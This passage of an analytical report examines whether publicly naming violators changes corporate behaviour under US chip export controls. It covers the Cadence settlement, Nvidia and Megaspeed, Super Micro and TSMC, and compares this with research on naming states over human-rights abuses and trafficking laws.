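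More inspections don't necessarily reduce diversion. An inspector learns only where the goods are on one day, and may be deceived even about that. In a recent chip-smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) says the alleged swap was recorded on 18 December 2025.

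### Why the announcement often follows the correction

BIS cannot put an American company on the Entity List, so the public usually learns of an American exporter's violation from a settlement or prosecution, which may come years later.

The investigation takes place in private. A company that discovers a violation can report itself to BIS and the Justice Department in the hope of a lower penalty. Otherwise it may first hear the accusations in a proposed charging letter, which BIS sends before it starts formal proceedings. The two sides then negotiate. If they settle, BIS publishes the letter, the agreement and the order together. By then the company has had strong reason to stop the illegal sales and improve its compliance, because the agencies consider both when they set the penalty.

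Reporting a violation to the government is also less embarrassing than announcing it publicly, since customers may not hear about it for years. This lowers D, the reputational loss from coming forward, in the earlier rule for when companies benefit from disclosure. Secrecy may therefore encourage companies to confess while making it harder for outsiders to tell whether fear of publicity influenced them.

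### Cadence

The Cadence case shows how late the announcement can come. Cadence sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List because it used American components in supercomputers that the US government believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes most of the events below.

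| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2015 | BIS lists NUDT; Cadence's export control officer tells staff the same day that sales will need licences |
| May 2015 | Cadence's head of sales in China tells colleagues to use an alias for the customer when writing in English |
| September 2020 | Cadence ends sales to the alias because of its links to NUDT |
| October 2020 | Cadence agrees to transfer the alias's contracts to Phytium, a related chip company |
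| March 2021 | Cadence stops dealing with Phytium after an internal compliance review |
| April 2021 | BIS adds Phytium to the Entity List |
| 28 July 2025 | The government announces the guilty plea and settlement |

Cadence had stopped supplying both customers more than four years before the government named it, so the announcement can't have caused it to stop, though fear of being caught may have. The Justice Department says Cadence stopped supplying Phytium because of its own review, but does not explain what prompted that review.

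BIS had publicly named the customer, NUDT, much earlier. Cadence's compliance officer responded by passing on the warning within hours, but its sales staff in China, who earned commissions, responded by concealing who the customer was and kept selling for five years. The alias, Central South CAD Center, did little to hide the customer's identity. A court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice gives the alias's address in Cadence's records as 54 Beiya Road, and NUDT's campus included 54 Deya Road in the same city.

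The sales to the alias were worth $45.3 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Cadence agreed to pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties, including about $45 million in forfeitures, and a civil penalty of $95.3 million. The two agencies credited some of the payments against each other, which reduced the total from about $213 million to the $140.6 million reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

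The $140.6 million penalty is about three times the value of the $45.3 million in sales, but it would not deter every company. Treating all $45.3 million as profit overstates the gain. On that assumption, and counting only the penalty, the sales would have been worth making if the company thought its chance of being caught was below 32%, because 0.32 × $140.6 million is about $45 million.

Cadence did not report itself. It received partial credit for cooperating, but prosecutors said it did not hand over relevant communications or arrange interviews with some staff in China without being pressed. They set the criminal fine 20% below the legal maximum. Excluding forfeitures, the fine was about $73 million, so the reduction was worth about $18 million.

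To make the correction last, the settlement also required Cadence to keep cooperating with the authorities, strengthen its compliance programme and complete two audits, according to DLA Piper (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* notes that the audits also cover the Chinese subsidiary. Cadence's compliance programme had already failed to prevent three unrelated violations, according to LexBlog. Customers downloaded controlled technology after BIS had listed them, although the programme required Cadence to end those transactions.

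Publishing the settlement may have had more effect on other exporters. BIS did not have to show that Cadence's managers knew the tools were going to NUDT, only that the company had reason to know and was aware of a high probability that they were. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) lists the evidence, including that the alias shared staff with NUDT, had a similar address and lacked a public presence or credit record. Cadence had obtained a letter of assurance from the customer, but BIS did not accept it as an excuse. The law firm told its readers that BIS expects other companies to learn from the case.

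A compliance officer at another company could turn that list into checks on customers. Nobody has measured how many did, and BIS has no count of exporters' violations comparable to the count of workplace violations that Johnson used.

### Companies with no reputation to lose

Unlike Cadence, a firm that exists only to smuggle chips has no shareholders, lawful customers or business to protect, so its reputational loss, R, is close to zero. If BIS puts the firm on the Entity List, the people behind it can set up another.

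In recent cases, prosecutors describe similar ways of hiding the buyer. Prosecutors in Tampa say that a company called Janford Realtor, which never completed a property deal, bought AI chips bound for China. Houston prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on goods with the name of a nonexistent brand. In October 2026, the Justice Department charged the owner of a California company, Earthmade Computer, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. He allegedly sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Most of these claims remain allegations.

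The resemblance suggests that closing one firm doesn't stop another from using the same route, but it doesn't prove that naming pushed the trade to other firms. The alleged Earthmade shipments ran from 2023 to 2024, before the prosecutions that began in 2025 could have pushed business towards the company. The alleged sticker-swapping is slightly better evidence that publicity failed to deter violations, because it took place in the same month that the Justice Department announced its case against the $160 million smuggling network.

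Estimates of chip smuggling are far too uncertain to show whether naming violators reduces it. The research organisation Epoch estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Even if naming a dozen firms had cut smuggling by a third, the drop would not be detectable in a range that wide.

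A shell company has nothing to lose from being named, so publicity has to influence the businesses the shell depends on. A manufacturer can refuse to supply a distributor that won't identify its customers. A server maker can check whether its machines are still where it delivered them, and a bank may notice that a property company is paying for processors. A scandal could damage the lawful business of all three, and often their share price.

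The name of a shell company soon goes out of date, so these businesses benefit more from learning how the last scheme worked. The next firm will have a different name, but like the last one, it may have no credit record and an address near a barred buyer's. Businesses can learn to spot these signs from a detailed settlement or indictment, but not from a list of names and addresses.

Each business can still blame another further along the supply chain. Infobae's *Secretario de Comercio interfirió en pesquisa sobre desvío de chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that smuggling happens among his customers' customers, or even further down. The legal standard in the Cadence case limits this defence, because a supplier that ignores obvious warning signs can be liable even if nobody proves that it knew.

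The government can also restrict a smuggling route without naming anybody. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the US. A new shell company in Malaysia now needs a licence whether or not the government has named it. Smugglers may respond by routing chips through another country or finding a buyer that qualifies for the exemption.

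### When the agency does not act

Chip suppliers have little to fear from these instruments if the government doesn't use them. Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025) reported that a BIS spokesperson promised "aggressive enforcement" in August 2025, but it also described an agency that had lost staff and was struggling to process licence applications.

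The Commerce and Justice Departments have jointly claimed 17 defendants in six investigations, while EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five prosecutions. Cadence alone would account for 29% of the $324 million in penalties that BIS reported for 2025 if BIS counted only its own penalty, or 43% if it counted the whole settlement. One large case can therefore make a year's enforcement look much tougher even if most violators face no more risk than before.

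Four unnamed people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement work said dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips reaching China had almost stopped in 2025, CBS News reported on 3 December 2026 in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. One put the number at "50 or 60" and said officials had cut the cases back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. The sources blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They said frustrated investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI.

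Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation that Lutnick had interfered "completely false". Commerce Department officials and Nvidia did not reply to CBS. The insiders' allegations are hard to judge from outside, because many investigations end without charges for good reasons. Their account overlaps with the government's own record, since they say some of the cases they passed to the FBI led to prosecutions.

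The Entity List is a partial check, because BIS must publish every addition. According to CBS, the agency added nobody after 9 October 2025 until it listed the chip buyer Megaspeed in November 2026. That gap is about 13 months, although the December report, citing sources, put it at 18. The last gap of a year or more was in 2008. Former officials told CBS that they had been unable to add anyone, but as many as 50 skilled staff had also left, so a lack of expertise may have contributed.

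In the decision rule, stalled cases lower both p, the chance of a legal penalty, and q, the chance of being publicly named. They also make it less reassuring that a supplier hasn't been named, because lawful customers can't tell whether BIS investigated it and found nothing wrong or never investigated it at all.

Public criticism may have prompted BIS to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. A majority of the committee that runs the list can add a company, and its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State and Defense had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". He complained about this on television in November 2026, while lawmakers were also demanding action. According to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon Thrown Under the Bus by His Own Team*, Commerce announced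 the listing on 23 November, within about two weeks of his interview.

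## Chip suppliers named in smuggling cases

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Asia before the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in November 2026. US officials had privately questioned Nvidia about Megaspeed for months before newspapers wrote about it, so the case allows a rough comparison of private pressure with publicity. The server maker Super Micro and the chip manufacturer TSMC have faced similar accusations.

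Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*.

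US investigators suspect that some of this hardware went on to China. Megaspeed also served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was not in itself illegal. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports that the company denies wrongdoing and says inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations.

### Private pressure and the no-sell list

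The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. That year it also asked Nvidia to find out how its products had been reaching China, according to Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*. Nvidia then asked Super Micro and Dell, which build servers around its chips, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia.

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, as the Commerce and Justice Departments later disclosed in a joint statement reported by MeriTalk. That same month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. It is unclear whether Nvidia's ban or the inspection came first.

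In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave senators the company's reason for the ban. He said that data centres often kept servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them, and that Nvidia had come to suspect Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Commerce's request for records may have prompted Nvidia to look harder, or Nvidia may have become suspicious on its own. Publicity about Megaspeed can't explain the ban, because there had been none when Nvidia imposed it.

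Megaspeed still received more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia's chips in about the eight months after the ban, according to shipping records cited in a New York Times investigation, which The Business Times republished as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. That is about $100 million a month, compared with about $140 million a month between early 2023 and November 2025. The two periods overlap, and Megaspeed had been growing quickly, so the ban may have reduced its purchases by more than these averages suggest.

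Other companies build Nvidia's chips into servers and resell them, so a buyer barred from direct sales can still get the chips from those companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether the ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

Nvidia also stayed in contact with Megaspeed. Huang's travel schedule for July 2025 included a dinner with the company in Beijing, although the New York Times could not establish whether the dinner took place.

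Nvidia probably gained little by continuing to supply Megaspeed (G in the decision rule). Megaspeed's known imports over almost three years were worth about 4% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in a single recent quarter. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, according to 444.hu's *Az Nvidia szerint minden a terveknek megfelelően megy* (2026). If that was also true in 2025, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else. Weak controls may therefore explain the later shipments better than greed does.

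### The missing Singapore figure

Soon after the ban, Nvidia stopped publishing how much it billed customers in Singapore, a figure that had drawn attention to possible smuggling. In the year to January 2025, it had billed them $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, but shipments to the country made up less than 2%, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek GPU smuggling probe shows Nvidia's Singapore GPU sales are 28% of* had discussed the mismatch in February 2025, when US officials were investigating whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained banned chips through Singapore.

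In the quarter ending in July 2025, Nvidia billed Singapore customers for $10.2 billion, or 22% of its revenue. Its next quarterly report had no separate figure for Singapore, according to UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting*, which summarises reporting by Fortune. Nvidia had begun dividing its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses.

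Nvidia said in its annual report that the new method gave a "better representation" of where its revenue came from, and it recalculated earlier periods in the same way. Nvidia did not answer when Fortune asked whether the change was connected to Megaspeed.

If a Chinese company buys chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, the old method counts the sale as Singaporean, while the new one could count it as Chinese. But the new method would not have exposed Megaspeed, which was itself headquartered in Singapore.

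The change also removed a warning sign. A sudden rise in bills sent to a country that received few chips gave investigators a reason to ask where the chips had gone, though the billing figure itself never showed this. Nvidia could have kept the billing information public by publishing both figures.

Nobody has shown that Nvidia made the change to hide anything. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, told Fortune that nobody could tell from public information whether export controls had anything to do with it. The timing is consistent with concealment, but also with Nvidia being tired of explaining that its invoices did not show where its chips were. On 2 December 2026, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia for an explanation by 14 December. The Securities and Exchange Commission was already investigating whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors,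 but the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, could not determine whether the investigation included the Singapore figure.

### A year of publicity about smuggling

The New York Times reported on the Megaspeed investigation in October 2025, and Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee* (Barua, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Huang's daughter, a marketing director at Nvidia, helped to shape the company's public response.

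Nvidia had long played down the possibility of smuggling. Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the New York Times that four Nvidia executives had claimed in spring 2025 that the company's checks made smuggling impossible. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the servers were too large and heavy to smuggle. Taiwanese prosecutors later accused a group of smuggling servers using forklifts and shipping containers.

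In December 2025, two months after the first reports on Megaspeed, Nvidia introduced software that can estimate where its chips are. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged it unlikely to work as a serious control on smuggling because customers could decline to install it. The publicity may have encouraged Nvidia to release the software, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to offer it, since it helps data centre operators find overheating and faulty chips.

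At least one of Megaspeed's other business partners left. Its Malaysian data centre landlord ended their contract in April 2026 and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The landlord may have been worried about the investigations or simply preferred another tenant.

The Senate Banking Committee website carries a June 2026 letter to Nvidia with questions about its compliance and the accuracy of its public statements on diversion. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that US officials criticised the company's checks on customers in early October. Nvidia replied that oversized orders by another customer, the Bangkok company OBON, were not a "red flag".

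At the end of October, Huang was still calling Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal". He said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the chips. That may be consistent with his later complaint about the boxes if Nvidia counted the chips in use but not those still packed, though uninstalled servers are also the easiest to move.

In the first year of publicity about Megaspeed, Nvidia issued denials and introduced an optional tracking tool. It had banned Megaspeed earlier, a month after Commerce privately asked for its sales records, but its chips kept reaching the company. The two periods aren't perfectly comparable, because Nvidia had less left to do about Megaspeed after the ban, and criminal investigators were still asking questions in private throughout the year.

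### November 2026

Nvidia's response changed after the story became a personal and political scandal.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late October | News outlets report US concern about Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive |
| 6 November | Bloomberg reports that Southeast Asian cloud companies must use Nvidia's tracking software to become official partners |
| 8–10 November | Nvidia's independent directors open an investigation and hire outside lawyers |
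| 12 November | Huang resigns; Kress becomes interim chief executive |
| 16 November | BIS announces a new export rule |
| 17 November | Nvidia's board creates a national security and export control committee, and says it does not intend to bring Huang back |
| 19 November | The export rule takes effect; California's Attorney General subpoenas Nvidia |
| 23 November | The board reinstates Huang; Commerce adds Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List |
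| 30 November | Nvidia announces new security posts and wider use of its tracking software |
| 3 December | Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee |

The export rule closed a gap that Megaspeed's business had made obvious. Earlier rules restricted shipping advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain licences. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

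Smuggling was one of several reasons for Nvidia to act that month. According to The Straits Times, Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspected her of working with Chinese intelligence, though they disagreed about the evidence, and China called the accusation "groundless". President Trump also intervened to get Huang reinstated. "I made the deal," he told CNBC, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*.

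The smuggling allegations had been public for a year before Nvidia's board created its oversight committee, which suggests that they alone were not enough to make the board act. By then, the board also faced questions about spying and its chief executive's judgement. But new evidence of smuggling also kept appearing. In late November, Bloomberg reported signs of restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang. The board may also have been responding to pressure that had built up over the year rather than to the latest scandal.

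The requirement for Southeast Asian partners is harder to attribute to the scandal. Bloomberg reported it two days before the board announced its investigation, and Nvidia may have decided on it earlier. But the requirement came shortly after US officials criticised Nvidia's checks, so pressure over smuggling is a plausible cause.

### Huang's testimony

Huang conceded to senators that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, but said the smuggling had happened among later buyers. He had abandoned his 2025 position, but that was not a change in Nvidia's conduct.

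In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. If BIS applied the "reason to know" standard from the Cadence case to Nvidia, Huang's sincere belief might not protect the company.

Neither the US nor Nvidia has established that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof but was still investigating. The joint statement of 17 November announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The criminal investigation was still open on 3 December. Megaspeed is on the Entity List, but being listed is not a conviction. The Justice Department has also subpoenaed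 Nvidia. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that Nvidia was cooperating and that investigators did not see it as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Nvidia keeps them, investigators will be able to compare them with Huang's testimony.

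### New posts and changed conduct

Huang's written testimony cited the new posts and the tracking software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as evidence that Nvidia took smuggling seriously. Some of these measures were older than the scandal. Nvidia (2026) had promoted Fleet Intelligence on its technical blog in May, mainly as a way for customers to monitor and improve large collections of chips.

| Measure | When it began | What changed in November 2026 |
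|---|---|---|
| Inspections at customers' sites | By mid-2025 | Nvidia said it would continue them |
| Ban on sales to Megaspeed | June 2025 | Commerce added legal restrictions |
| Fleet Intelligence | December 2025, optional | Required for some foreign customers |
| Export control committee of the board | 17 November 2026 | New |
| Chief compliance officer | Announced 23 November 2026 | New, but Nvidia was still looking for someone at the end of the month |
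| Vice president for global intelligence and national security | Announced 30 November 2026 | New |
| Halt to AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries | After the new export rule | New, but the law probably explains it |

Nvidia seems to have needed someone in charge of export compliance. Huang portrayed its general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for it, but Teter told lawmakers that he was not. According to the New York Times, about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its export compliance team.

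The new compliance officer may have limited independence. On 23 November Nvidia said the officer would report to a committee of the board. A week later, after reinstating Huang, it said the officer would report to him and the board. Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers* quotes John Busenbark, a management professor, who called the post "more ceremonial than substantive". The post could still become useful if the officer has the authority to block a sale, but Nvidia had not made clear whether that was the case.

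The wider tracking requirement is a more substantial change. Nvidia now says companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips must install Fleet Intelligence. It previously strongly opposed proposals in Congress to put tracking devices on chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

Nvidia's method for locating a chip relies partly on timing messages sent over a network. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a message takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, though, because a busy network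 also causes delays.

At the end of November, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, about a third of the lowest estimate (290,000) of how many advanced chips smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. The covered chips may also belong mostly to customers who aren't involved in smuggling. A smuggler can remove a server before anyone installs the software, and Nvidia would find out only if it noticed that an expected chip never appeared. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not announced a penalty for customers who don't comply.

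Nvidia also advised its cloud customers to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business, and stopped sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Both steps followed or anticipated new legal restrictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026), Kress said that Nvidia had also stopped shipping H200 chips to China. BIS had licensed those sales, so stopping them did not correct a violation.

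In his written testimony, Huang did not mention any cancelled orders or say how many buyers Nvidia had refused. Those numbers would show much more about Nvidia's conduct than a list of new posts. The timing of the announcements is also a reason for caution, because Nvidia announced the measures of 30 November after the New York Times asked about the company's oversight, and one day before Huang had to answer questions from House members under oath.

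### What the share price measured

Nvidia's shares rose by 31.5% on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*. The Vanguard USA reported that the rise erased the losses from Huang's absence. If it erased them exactly, the shares had fallen by about 24%, because a share that drops from $100 to $76 must rise by about 31.5% to recover. That fall would be about 20 times the average loss that Wiggenhorn and colleagues found after export violations.

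But most of the fall can't have been a penalty for smuggling. On the day the shares recovered, the evidence against Megaspeed was no weaker, and the US government added the company to the Entity List. If investors had mainly been worried about smuggling, the listing should have lowered the price. The good news that day was Huang's return, so the rise mostly reflects how much investors valued him as chief executive.

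The rise may also partly reflect relief about legal risk, since investors could have taken the White House's support for Huang as a sign that the government would be lenient with Nvidia. An event study can't separate these effects because the news arrived on the same day.

The shares fell more than 9% between 23 November and 3 December. That could reflect concern about the hearings, a broader market decline, or investors deciding they had overpaid out of relief. A better test would be Nvidia's abnormal return in October 2025, when the New York Times reported on Megaspeed and Huang's job was not in doubt.

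Some investors objected to the board's conduct. Mark Levine, who helps manage New York City's pension funds, said the board had proved that it was not independent. The funds hold about five million Nvidia shares, but they couldn't stop the reinstatement. The credit rating agency S&P warned of a possible downgrade, partly because of the smuggling allegations. A lower rating could make borrowing more expensive, but the company has little need to borrow because it earns more than $65 billion in a quarter.

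The fall in Nvidia's shares also affected the government. Trump acknowledged that concern about a falling stock market had helped persuade him to support the return of Huang, the chief executive. The severe loss of market value led to Huang's return, but it is not clear that it led to better controls on exports.

### Super Micro

Super Micro is closer to the alleged smuggling than Nvidia because US prosecutors have charged people from inside the company, though not the company itself. In March 2026 the Justice Department accused a co-founder and two other people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The co-founder has denied the charges, according to CBS News.

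Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine more people in August over an alleged scheme to send 74 servers, worth nearly $40 million, to China. They allege that the group worked with staff at Super Micro and an Nvidia employee.

The US case began privately. Commerce's export investigators started it and later brought in the FBI, a former law enforcement official told CBS News. CBS's sources linked the FBI's involvement to stalled cases at Commerce. Super Micro had known about the general risk of smuggling since at least December 2024, when news outlets reported Nvidia's request for spot checks. Super Micro said then that it complied with US export rules and would act against unauthorised exports.

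Those 2024 reports described how smugglers deceived inspectors, in some cases by copying the serial numbers of real servers onto other machines. The alleged sticker swap before a Commerce inspection in December 2025 came a year later. Publishing the details of a scheme helps a supplier only if its inspectors then learn to check more than the sticker, for example by switching on the machine.

After the March charges, Super Micro put the two defendants it employed on leave and ended its relationship with the third, a contractor. The co-founder left the board, and the company appointed an acting head of compliance. Removing people accused of smuggling is a change in conduct, but almost any company would do it after an indictment. It doesn't show whether Super Micro now checks its customers more carefully.

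Super Micro's shares fell by about a third the day after the charges became public. This is better evidence of how investors react to smuggling than Nvidia's share price, because the accusation was the main news. But the fall reflects more than a loss of reputation, since investors could also expect fines, the loss of the sales in question and a risk that Nvidia would send its scarce chips to other server makers. They may have been especially nervous because the company had already had accounting problems.

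In 2006, Super Micro pleaded guilty to exporting computer parts to Iran without a licence and paid a criminal fine of $150,000. The second case against it came 20 years later and is unproven, so the two cases are weak evidence of whether the first made the company more careful.

### TSMC

The accusation against TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others, was based on an AI processor made by Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Canadian research firm TechInsights took the processor apart in October 2024 and found silicon that TSMC had manufactured. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

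TechInsights told TSMC about the discovery before it became public. TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying a customer whose design matched the silicon. Reuters later identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

TSMC therefore acted after private notice, as the companies in Gender Shades appear to have done. It also had a strong legal reason to hurry, because supplying Huawei without a licence could violate US export rules. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

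TSMC could identify the buyer more easily than Nvidia could. TSMC makes each chip to a particular customer's design, so the design shows who ordered it. Nvidia sells identical chips to many buyers and can trace one only with a serial number and an honest record of each resale. TSMC could also stop the supply itself because it was the only manufacturer of that chip, whereas other companies could keep reselling Nvidia's products.

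In 2025 TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei processor and again found silicon from TSMC. TSMC said the chip appeared to be the same one TechInsights had found in 2024, and that it was no longer in production. Huawei may have been using up a stockpile. If so, the halt in production lasted, but chips delivered before it will keep appearing in new products until the stockpile runs out.

In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, according to Reuters. In January 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added Sophgo to the Entity List. These measures make it hard to know whether TSMC would have tightened its checks on other customers voluntarily.

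### The three suppliers compared

The clearest changes in conduct came when suppliers cut off particular customers. TSMC halted Sophgo's orders and Nvidia banned Megaspeed, both before the press had named the customer. Publicity was followed by broader measures, such as Nvidia's tracking requirement and new compliance roles at Nvidia and Super Micro, but these are harder to check and most are very recent.

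| Supplier | Who named it publicly | Private pressure beforehand | Response | Whether the change lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | The press from October 2025; later senators and the Treasury Secretary | Commerce's requests in 2024 and May 2025 | Ban on Megaspeed before publicity; tracking requirement and new posts afterwards | More than $800 million of equipment reached Megaspeed after the ban; too early to judge the later measures |
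| Super Micro | US prosecutors in March 2026; Taiwanese prosecutors in August 2026 | Nvidia's request for spot checks in 2024; a Commerce investigation | Suspended or cut ties with the people charged; appointed an acting head of compliance | Unknown |
| TSMC | TechInsights and the press in October 2024 | TechInsights' private notice | Halted the customer and told the US government | Probably, if the silicon found in 2025 came from old stock |

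## How naming a company differs from naming a state

Governments, campaign groups and the United Nations were publicly accusing states of wrongdoing long before anyone accused an AI developer of breaking a safety promise, so researchers have decades of cases to study. But Snyder (2019) calls the findings on human rights mixed and says cause and effect are hard to sort out. Companies also differ from states in ways that could make naming them more or less effective.

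### Human-rights abuses

In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Each year, she gave a country one point for each of three kinds of critic that named it: Amnesty International, the news magazines Newsweek and The Economist, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at the country's conduct a year later, allowing for its earlier abuses, wealth, population, wars and type of government.

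Torture and disappearances tended to rise. For each additional kind of critic, a country's torture score was 0.047 higher on a scale from 0 to 2. A country that all three kinds of critic had named would therefore score about 0.14 higher than one that none had named, a small difference. Abuses of political rights, such as unfair elections, tended to fall, and the fall was statistically significant after three years but not after one.

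Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A government can pass an election law more easily than it can control every police officer and prison guard. Some rulers may also use violence to cancel out a reform, for example by holding the election foreigners asked for and then attacking the opposition to avoid losing.

Critics may also name countries where violence is already about to worsen, in which case naming would not be the cause of the increase. To allow for this, Hafner-Burton predicted naming from other facts that she assumed had no direct effect on abuses, such as the size of a country's armed forces. That assumption is doubtful, since more soldiers give a government more means of repression. She advises particular caution about the results on terror.

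A company can also respond to criticism by changing its written policy but not its conduct. xAI published the safety framework its critics had demanded, then released a model that appeared to break the framework's main rule.

### Laws against human trafficking

In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) studied a much more specific demand. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that rates what other countries do about human trafficking. Tier 1 is the best rating and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3. Kelley and Simmons measured how quickly countries made all forms of trafficking a crime between 2000 and 2011.

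In any given year, countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as countries outside it. If a country outside the report had a 14% chance of passing the law within five years, a country in it would have about a 42% chance. The effect also depended on the rating.

| Rating | Likelihood of passing the law, compared with a country not in the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
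| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

Even countries with the best rating were more likely to act than countries the US did not rate, perhaps because they wanted to keep that rating. Officials also took the ratings personally. When Pakistan moved off the watch list, its Interior Ministry publicly credited the minister.

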